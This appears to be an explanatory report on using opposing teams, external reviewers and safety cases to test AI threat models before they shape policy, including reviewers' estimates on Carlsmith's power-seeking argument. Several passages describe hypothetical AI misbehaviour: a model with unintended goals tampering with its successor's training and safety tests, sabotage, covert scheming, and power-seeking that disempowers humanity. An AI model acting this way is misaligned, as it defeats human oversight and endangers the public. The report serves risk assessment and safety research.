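# Using Opposing Teams to Test AI Threat Models Before They Inform Policy

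## What threat models are and how opposing teams test them

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm with an AI system, by which steps and under which conditions. Governments and AI companies rely on threat models to decide which dangers to test for and how strict the rules should be. The worst events in these accounts have never happened, so nobody can check a threat model against past cases, and a mistake can go unnoticed for years. One remedy, borrowed mostly from military and intelligence work, is to have people argue over the threat model before anyone acts on it. An attacking team looks for errors, a defending team makes the best case for the model, and a decision maker gets the result. It is unclear whether this makes the final risk estimate more accurate or just more contested.

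### Pathways, misuse and loss of control

The phrase "threat modelling" comes from computer security, where it refers to threats to a system, such as the ways a thief could get into a database. People who manage AI risk usually use it to mean threats from a system to society, and policy debates are mostly about these. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats".

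A threat model usually contains several risk pathways, each a route from a starting condition to a catastrophic outcome. Each step in a pathway is a link, and an analyst can assign it a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. One pathway can also feed into another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes "precursor" pathways, in which a model now in use weakens a company's safety systems, or staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the resulting weakness.

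Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause severe harm deliberately. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might want to release a dangerous pathogen but lack the laboratory skill. They turn to an AI model each time they would otherwise get stuck, and eventually succeed. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the most common threat models at the major developers include biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up all the other dangers.

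Loss-of-control risk is the chance that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. For example, a company might use a model to write much of the code that trains its next model. If the current model has picked up a goal that nobody intended, it could alter the training so that its successor shares the goal, and tamper with the safety tests that would have caught the change. By the time staff notice, the successor could be running in too many places to withdraw. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for such an outcome: the system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely on how likely these conditions are to occur together.

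The two categories can overlap. A person might misuse a model that is also pursuing aims of its own, and Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's safety framework, which treats misuse and misalignment separately, does not cover this combination. Definitions of catastrophe also differ. The definition in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example. Two teams using these different definitions could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a threat is catastrophic.

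### How a threat model comes to shape policy

Threat models usually inform policy through thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company keeps a threat model for each area of danger, uses it to set a measurable level of capability, and promises not to deploy a model above that level until it has built sufficient safeguards. The threat model therefore determines what the company tests for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rules, which tie the threshold to whether a model would "uniquely enable" an essential part of a pathway. If an analyst picks the wrong part, the threshold will be in the wrong place. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Lawmakers have since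 drawn on the same practice. SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has them write scenarios showing how each risk could occur. Ministers also receive threat models simply as advice. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a mandate from world leaders at a 2023 summit, sets out the hazards without recommending any particular policy.

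### Two activities called red teaming

"Red-teaming" a risk can mean either challenging the assumptions in a plan or attacking a system to find its flaws. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, the US Army began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Computer security adopted the term for specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission, and AI companies use it in a similar sense. Majumdar and colleagues criticize the companies for continuing to look for flaws in the model but dropping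 the critical thinking about plans.

Opposing teams that review a threat model look for errors in its estimates. They might show that a ministry overestimated how much forbidden instructions from a chatbot would help a novice. Testing the chatbot itself is different, because those testers look for faults in the system, such as a way to get it to hand over the instructions.

Threat models depend on safeguard testing because their probability estimates draw on the results. If testers spend two weeks trying to break a safeguard and fail, their failure is evidence about one link in a misuse pathway, and somebody will lower the estimated probability of that link. The team attacking the threat model should then ask how much access the testers had and whether real attackers would have given up so soon. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show the risks are low, since red teams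 often miss flaws, especially when they lack access or resources.

### Five ways to arrange the argument

The main ways to structure opposing teams differ in who argues, whether they believe their arguments, and what the reader receives at the end.

| Structure | Who argues | Do they believe it? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One person or team, against the prevailing view | Not necessarily; it is a role | A critique |
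| Dialectical inquiry | One side for a plan, another for a rival plan | Not necessarily | A critique plus a rival plan built on different assumptions |
| Team A/Team B exercise | The official team and a rival team, using the same evidence | Usually, if organisers choose people for their views | Two assessments and a confrontation between them |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who already disagree, under agreed rules | Yes | A joint account of what the disagreement rests on |
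| External review | An organisation outside the developer | Yes; reviewers give their own judgement | A published assessment of the developer's argument |

The devil's advocate is the oldest of these methods as a formal office. The Vatican created it in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, as *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* recounts. The same paper likens Team A/Team B analysis to courtroom trials and school debates, though a court also has a judge and rules of evidence, and a policy exercise may have neither. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of methods for American intelligence analysts, recommends devil's advocacy for testing a single, strongly held view. Team A/Team B is suitable when people already hold two rival sets of assumptions about a problem.

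Belief has its own column because it may affect how well a structure works. In group-decision experiments, assigned critics affected groups differently from genuine dissenters, who argue against a position because they think it is wrong.

External review is now the most visible form of opposing-team testing in AI. A developer writes a risk report arguing how large the risk from its models is, and outsiders assess it. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the sabotage risk from two of its models was "very low but not negligible". When METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the evidence generally clear but objected in multiple places to the strength of the reasoning. A reviewer who works only from the developer's document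 can miss whatever the developer never considered. Barrett and colleagues tried to avoid this by drawing up their own risk pathways and building three counter-cases, which took six people about a day a week for three months.

### Why the direction of attack matters

Attacking a claim of danger tends to lower the estimated risk, while attacking a claim of safety tends to raise it. Much of this difference comes from how the two kinds of claim are structured.

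A claim that one pathway is dangerous depends on every link holding. If a pathway has five links, each with a probability of 50% given the ones before, the whole pathway has a probability of about 3%. If the attacking team shows that one link's probability is really 10%, the figure drops to about 0.6%, even if the other four estimates are correct. A claim that a model is safe, by contrast, requires every pathway to be unlikely, including pathways nobody has written down, so the attacking team can refute it by finding a single plausible pathway.

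Barrett and colleagues challenged a premise of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The company argued that a model covertly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test). Tests then indicated that Gemini lacked the capabilities it would need. Barrett and colleagues disputed that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460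 million. Neither event involved stealth, only a privileged position and a failure of ordinary checks.

The examples, or at least CrowdStrike, undermine the premise, but they are weaker evidence of danger. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, and both events were accidents. They show what one bad change can do, but not how likely a misaligned model is to make one. If a premise fails, the safety argument no longer justifies confidence, but the true risk may still be small.

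Attacking a claim of danger tends to lower the estimated risk, but a good team will sometimes raise it, for instance by showing that one step in the pathway is easier than the claim's defenders thought. The team's job is therefore to find errors in both directions. Still, because developers mostly publish claims of safety, published reviews mostly attack those claims, and readers should expect the reviews to raise risk estimates whether or not the developers were careless.

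Whether a critique attacks a claim of safety or a claim of danger also matters when someone has to decide on safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. Under that rule, a successful attack on a claim of safety is enough to trigger safeguards. If safeguards instead required proof of danger, a successful attack on the claim of danger would be enough to prevent them. An equally sound critique can therefore change policy under one rule and have no effect under another.

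### What could go right, and what could go wrong

The case for opposing teams starts from ordinary human weakness. Confirmation bias is the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already thinks, and a person who has spent months building a pathway is badly placed to see the hole in it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* opens with this "mind-set" problem: analysts work from incomplete and ambiguous information, often about people who are hiding their intentions. Groups add pressure to agree. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, by the account of Majumdar and colleagues, Israeli analysts were unanimous that Arab troop movements posed no threat. Israeli intelligence afterwards set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. (The "tenth man" who must disagree whenever nine others concur is partly an invention of the film *World War Z*.)

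People who estimate a risk may also have an interest in the result. A developer that wants to release a model gains from a low estimate, so Anthropic rules out external reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on companies like itself. An organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has some reason to prefer a high estimate, as does a security agency that wants a larger budget. Opposing teams cannot remove these motives, but they can at least let people with opposing interests challenge each other openly.

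Opposing teams can also do harm. A person assigned to object will do so whether or not the claim deserves it, and threat models are easy to object to. A critic can answer any claim of danger by saying that nobody has ever done it, and any claim of safety by saying that nobody has ruled the danger out. Both remarks are usually true, but neither helps a minister much in judging the size of the risk. Whoever picks the teams may also determine the answer. Critics have long made this charge against the 1976 Team B exercise, in which outside experts reassessed the Soviet threat. Even when the teams are honest, giving each view one team can make specialists look evenly divided when nineteen in twenty agree.

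These errors do harm in either direction. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Invented doubt leads to delay when it concerns a real danger, and to restrictions that protect nobody when it concerns a sound safety argument.

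## Breaking a risk pathway into claims that can be attacked

Nobody can refute "AI could black out the country", because it is unclear what would count as a refutation. An attacking team needs smaller claims, each with a threshold and a probability. Suppose the worry is that criminals will use an AI model to cause a catastrophic power cut. An analyst might divide it into five links (the example and all its numbers are invented):

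1. A criminal group tries to take down a national power grid within five years: 0.5.
2. A publicly available AI model shows the group a way into the grid operator's office network that it would not have found alone: 0.4.
3. From the office network, the group reaches the machines that control the grid: 0.3.
4. The operator's staff fail to shut the intruders out in time: 0.5.
5. The power stays off long enough to kill more than 50 people: 0.2.

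Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier links. The figure for link 4, for instance, is the chance that staff would fail to stop a group good enough to have already reached the control machines, which is probably higher than the chance that they would fail to stop an average hacker.

The probability of the whole pathway is the product of these conditional probabilities. For three links A, B and C:

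P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Longer pathways work the same way. Here, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

If there are several pathways, the catastrophe happens when any one of them succeeds. The analyst therefore multiplies the chances that each pathway fails and subtracts the result from one:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

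This formula holds only if the pathways are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the chances of the others. When all the probabilities are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer.

Suppose two teams argue over the claim that this threat is serious. The attacking team finds that most grid operators keep their control machines on a separate network, and it persuades everyone to halve the probability of link 3 to 0.15. The total falls to 0.3%. The defending team then proposes a second route, in which an angry employee who already has access to the control machines gets a model to write the sabotage code. It estimates the risk from this route at 0.4%. The combined risk is 1 − 0.997 × 0.996, or about 0.7%, which is slightly higher than the original estimate even though the attacking team was right about link 3.

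A review is biased if it lets the teams only challenge links in the pathway or only propose new routes to the harm, because each move helps one side. Teams that can only discuss the listed links will miss every route the analyst forgot, and teams that can only propose routes will collect scenarios that nobody has challenged. When the claim under review is that a model is safe, the roles reverse, so the team attacking the claim proposes routes and the team defending it challenges links. A published list of pathways, such as Anthropic's list of ways a model might commit sabotage, gives reviewers something to criticize and add to.

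Teams should also check whether the routes are independent. If two independent routes each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%, but if a single hidden condition decides both, it is 40%. In the power-grid example, both routes might require control machines that obey any command without checking it. If the attacking team shows that the machines do check commands, it has ruled out both routes.

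### How reviewers tested Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI describes a loss-of-control pathway, and dozens of people have estimated the probability of each link. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI system with the wrong goals would have a reason to take power from people. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on a team that wrote up the beliefs behind the organisation's spending. According to his *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the team wanted even a reader who distrusted its staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or "tell us where we were going wrong".

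The argument has six premises, all of which concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith's 2021 probability estimate for each premise is in brackets and is conditional on the premises above it.

1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them.
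2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-Impact Failures (65%): some of the deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion in damage.
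5. Disempowerment (40%): the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe (95%): this is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have had.

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith called the number unstable, and found that low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The 5% figure is also a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power even if some of the premises are false. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

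Open Philanthropy commissioned written reviews and published twelve of them, from reviewers including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. Each reviewer raised objections and gave a probability for each premise. Open Philanthropy then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. About half of them were also AI experts. The superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022, and then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. More superforecasters joined, and the group gave its final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares the results with the original report.

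| Who | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
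| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, median | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
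| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, used a shorter chain: 85% for Timelines, 95% for something like Alignment Difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe given both. That comes to about 77%, and Soares put the overall risk above it. (Some of the anonymous computer scientist's answers are ambiguous, and may rest on a misreading of the Catastrophe premise.)

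The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of more than three million, but most of that comes from two of Thorstad's numbers, 0.1% for Alignment Difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment. Replacing each with Carlsmith's 40% raises Thorstad's total to 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's. Among the other reviewers, moderate disagreements multiply into large ones. Kokotajlo's figure is five times Garfinkel's for Alignment Difficulty, about three times for Disempowerment, and two and a half times for Timelines. With the smaller gaps on the other premises, Kokotajlo's total is about a hundred times Garfinkel's.

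Wallace and the anonymous engineer show why it helps to look at each step of the argument. Both put the overall risk at 2%, so a survey that recorded only the total would have counted them as agreeing, but their reasons differed. Wallace doubted that such systems would be possible by 2070 and that safe ones would be much harder to build, but thought serious failures almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer thought the systems would arrive, but expected people to learn from early accidents how to prevent the worst ones. The two would want quite different evidence, and probably different policies.

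The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most about the last three premises, which they thought less likely by a combined factor of about fifty. Disempowerment alone accounted for a factor of eight. They thought the first three premises likelier than Carlsmith did, by a combined factor of two. Their answers are now more than three years old, and AI has advanced so much since then that the doubts about Timelines look weaker now. But updating that premise would not close the gap. Even with Timelines and Incentives both set at 100%, Carlsmith's other figures give an overall probability of 10%, and the superforecasters' give 0.3%.

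Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, and the reasons were partly good. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is also largely an ethical question, and forecasting skill helps little with those. However, Carlsmith admitted in the original report that the friends and colleagues who discussed the issue most were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it. A group chosen for its forecasting record is a useful check on that selection, even if its members explain their reasoning badly.

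In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a fuller version of an earlier objection, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that AI systems will therefore pursue it at humanity's expense. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An AI system that wanted some power would also not necessarily want enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad grants that training can produce wrong goals, but the known examples are mild or involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

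This is a fair criticism of the reasoning behind Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. It gives much less support to a figure of 0.1%, because a premise can be true even if nobody has argued well for it. Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is stronger evidence that the model can identify the right answer than that it, or a more capable successor, would act on it.

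### Does multiplying many steps understate the risk?

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that the six-premise format itself pushed estimates down. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

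Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a pathway look too unlikely. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps really happened. If Trump has won the first primaries, Silver's picture of Republican voters was mistaken, so the later stages should look easier too. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any ten-step pathway at most an 11% chance, however likely each step is. And a sceptic who wants a low number can always add more steps.

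The Carlsmith reviews contain some signs of the problem. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' questionnaire described the bias and asked them to compare their product with a direct estimate. One of them gave answers that multiply to about 0.007% but put the overall risk at 5%. For another, the product was 0.4% and the overall estimate was 15%. In the group's final answers, the median overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of the six medians. These gaps don't prove that the higher figures are right. The product of several medians need not match the median overall estimate, and people may have misread a premise.

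Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies was one of Yudkowsky's examples, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agreed that conditioning on surprising events is hard, but argued that listing the steps makes people think about each one and guards against excessive optimism about plans. Businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and Kaufman thinks it works much better than guessing the final rate. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a business can measure how many people complete each step, and nobody can do that for most steps toward an AI catastrophe.

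The best reply to Yudkowsky is that leaving the steps out also introduces bias. A claim like "AI will take over" contains many conditions, and readers who don't see them listed may forget that all of them have to hold. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) describes an experiment in which students read about a woman named Linda and estimated how many women like her had various jobs. Students who saw only "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average number than students who saw only "bank tellers", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When one group of students saw both descriptions, most avoided the mistake. A detailed threat model can mislead in the same way as the longer description, because each added detail makes the story more believable but less probable. Listing the links lets readers see the parts alongside the whole, as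 the students who saw both descriptions did.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky identified. Someone lists many alternative ways for an event to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each, which makes the total much too high. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a combined risk of about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the combined risk is just under 10%.

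It makes sense to ask for both the product of the premise probabilities and a direct estimate of the overall risk, and to have people explain any large difference. Carlsmith tried a version of this by recasting his six-premise argument with three premises, and again as a list of reasons things would go well. All the versions were consistent with a risk of about 5%. This is weak evidence, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because he wrote every version after getting used to the original six numbers. Estimates from reviewers who had never seen the first version would be a better test.

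### Safety cases and their defeaters

A safety case also breaks a large claim into smaller ones, but it records the reasons for and against each one in words. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety. A typical case has a main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom, often in a diagram so that a reader can see what supports each claim.

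A "defeater" is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented case for the claim that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In it, the developer promises to notice a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Detecting the attack, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown would fit into seven days only if there were no delays between them, so the case states that assumption as a separate claim, where a challenger can find it. The case also cites a successful test as evidence that the shutdown would work. The defeater is that the test may not represent real conditions, because staff may not follow the procedure under real pressure.

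There are three main types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a real shutdown that took ten days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as a lack of proper test records. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For instance, staff might have passed the test only because they knew about it a week ahead.

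The type of defeater matters when someone has to quantify an objection. A rebutting defeater gives a direct reason to think the claim is false. The other two only remove support for the claim, so a decision maker still has any other reasons to believe it. Thorstad's main objection to Carlsmith is an undercutting defeater, because Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that catastrophic power-seeking follows.

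People can also attach probabilities to safety cases, and long cases then have the same problem as long pathways. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated that to be 95% confident in a safety case fragment with just seven parts, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each, the total is 70%. A reviewer reluctant to go above 95% for anything would therefore reject almost every long safety case, including sound ones. Intuition tends to err in the other direction, towards too much confidence. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how complex systems such as nuclear reactors can be likely to fail even when each component is very reliable. The seven-part calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the case needs all of them. Several different arguments for the same claim could make it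 stronger.

Many safety engineers distrust such totals. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view. They used a method whose own developers regard its totals as useful mainly for comparing versions of a case. A list of defeaters may therefore help a decision maker more than the final percentage. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want people from outside the company to help find defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

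*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a list, for a case that adds oversight and other safeguards to Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm. The paper's table sorts the defeaters by whether they attack the controls on the AI system, the claim that the system lacks a dangerous ability, or the structure of the argument. Many of them would invalidate a case that relied on inability alone, but they weaken the case less when there are also controls to catch a dangerous system.

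One defeater in the table is that two claims about the system's abilities depend on the same indirect testing method, so a flaw in that method would undermine both, even though they look like separate evidence. Other defeaters remain open, meaning that the case needs more evidence or argument at those points, but it will not necessarily fail. The table lists at least one defeater, rated high, that neither can resolve. The longer employees work with AI agents, the more their behaviour may change in ways nobody can foresee. Whoever approves the system has to accept that doubt or restrict how employees use the agents.

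## Assigned devil's advocates compared with genuine dissenters

An organisation can assign one of its own people to look for the defeaters in a safety case or the weak link in a pathway, or it can listen to someone who already thinks the case is wrong. Researchers have studied both approaches for decades, mostly with students or managers making business decisions. Groups with an assigned critic usually decide better than groups without one, and genuine disagreement usually helps more than an assigned role. Participants estimated a probability in hardly any of the experiments, so applying the results to risk estimates takes some care.

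### Three ways to run the meeting

Suppose four officials have to review the invented estimate from the previous section, a 0.6% chance that criminals use an AI model to cause a deadly power cut.

Under consensus, the usual comparison in these experiments, the officials talk until all four can accept an answer. Nobody has the job of objecting.

Under devil's advocacy, the officials first write down the estimate and its assumptions. A critic then attacks it, perhaps by arguing that two of the five probabilities come from the same unreliable survey. The critic doesn't have to offer a better number. The officials respond to the critique and revise their estimate. *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin and Shapiro, 1982) describes the same steps for business teams, which develop a plan, present it, hear the critique, and write a final plan.

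In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also build a complete rival plan from the same facts. If the first estimate is based on grid staff having an even chance of shutting out the intruders, the critics might assume that the staff nearly always fail, which would raise the total to about 1%. The two sides debate, agree on one set of assumptions, and use it to work out a final estimate. Chanin and Shapiro ran a version in which three students each presented a rival plan for up to four minutes. The team argued about the plans for up to 12 minutes, then had six minutes to agree on assumptions and 45 to complete the final plan.

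### Assigned critics against no critic

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a laboratory. Groups using either of the first two produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, but the consensus groups were happier and more willing to accept their decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers involved in strategic planning. Again, the groups with structured conflict made better decisions but accepted them less readily. With practice, groups decided better and faster and reacted more favourably to the process. If a ministry finds its first opposing-team exercise slow and unpleasant, that is therefore weak evidence about how later ones would go.

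Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation for these results in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. They compared the quality of each group's work with the average for its individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry beat that average, but consensus groups did not, so discussion in the consensus groups had added little measurable value.

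Chanin and Shapiro used a more concrete measure, profit. They put 200 business students into 51 teams, and each team ran a simulated company for twelve quarters. Teams using devil's advocacy made $808,000, compared with $438,000 for teams that organised themselves, and teams using the dialectical procedure made more than either. These figures deserve little weight because they assigned whole classes, only two to each procedure, and gave the teams using devil's advocacy or the dialectical procedure a departmental structure that the self-organised teams lacked. On several other measures, devil's advocacy had no reliable advantage.

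Researchers have long argued about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically combined the results of past experiments and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years, in which the experiments favoured devil's advocacy while case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

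The experiments are better evidence because a case study rarely shows what the same company would have decided without the procedure. But Fjermestad notes that managers took part as leaders in the case studies and not in the experiments, and people may argue differently when their boss is present. The best procedure may also depend on who takes part. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. Devil's advocacy groups whose members scored low on cognitive complexity (roughly, the ability to see a problem from several angles) made worse recommendations than all the other groups.

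### When the critic means it

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted for years that anyone could fake dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) carries Nemeth's account of two experiments on the question, both published in 2001. In the first, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much money to award an injured person for pain and suffering. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000, on a scale that ran past $525,000. The messages that each participant saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups the script had one person argue for a high award. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed that they were the person's real opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

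Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter wrote more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in support of the position they already held.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's own view, but knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument and that the third agreed with it. After discussing a management problem for eight rounds, participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the real dissenter led them to propose more solutions and more creative ones.

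The result for the third advocate is surprising because this person held the same belief as the real dissenter, everyone knew it, and the two typed the same sentences. The only difference was that someone had asked the advocate to argue. But neither experiment used a task with a right answer, so although real dissent changed how people thought, the results don't show that it led them to better decisions.

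Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether genuine dissent and devil's advocates reduce confirmation bias in a group's search for evidence, a problem that matters directly for threat models. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Genuine dissent did more than the devil's advocate to prevent one-sided searching. The members' confidence helped to explain the effect, presumably because a group that is less sure of itself has more reason to look for evidence that it is wrong.

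The clearest evidence on decision quality comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). A hidden profile is a problem that a group can solve only by combining facts that different members hold. Students in groups of three acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the other three had four good and six bad. But each student had seen only some of these points, and from those points the best candidate looked worse than the rest. The researchers formed the groups according to which candidate each student had preferred beforehand.

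| Group of three | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Had all the information from the start | 19 | 100% |

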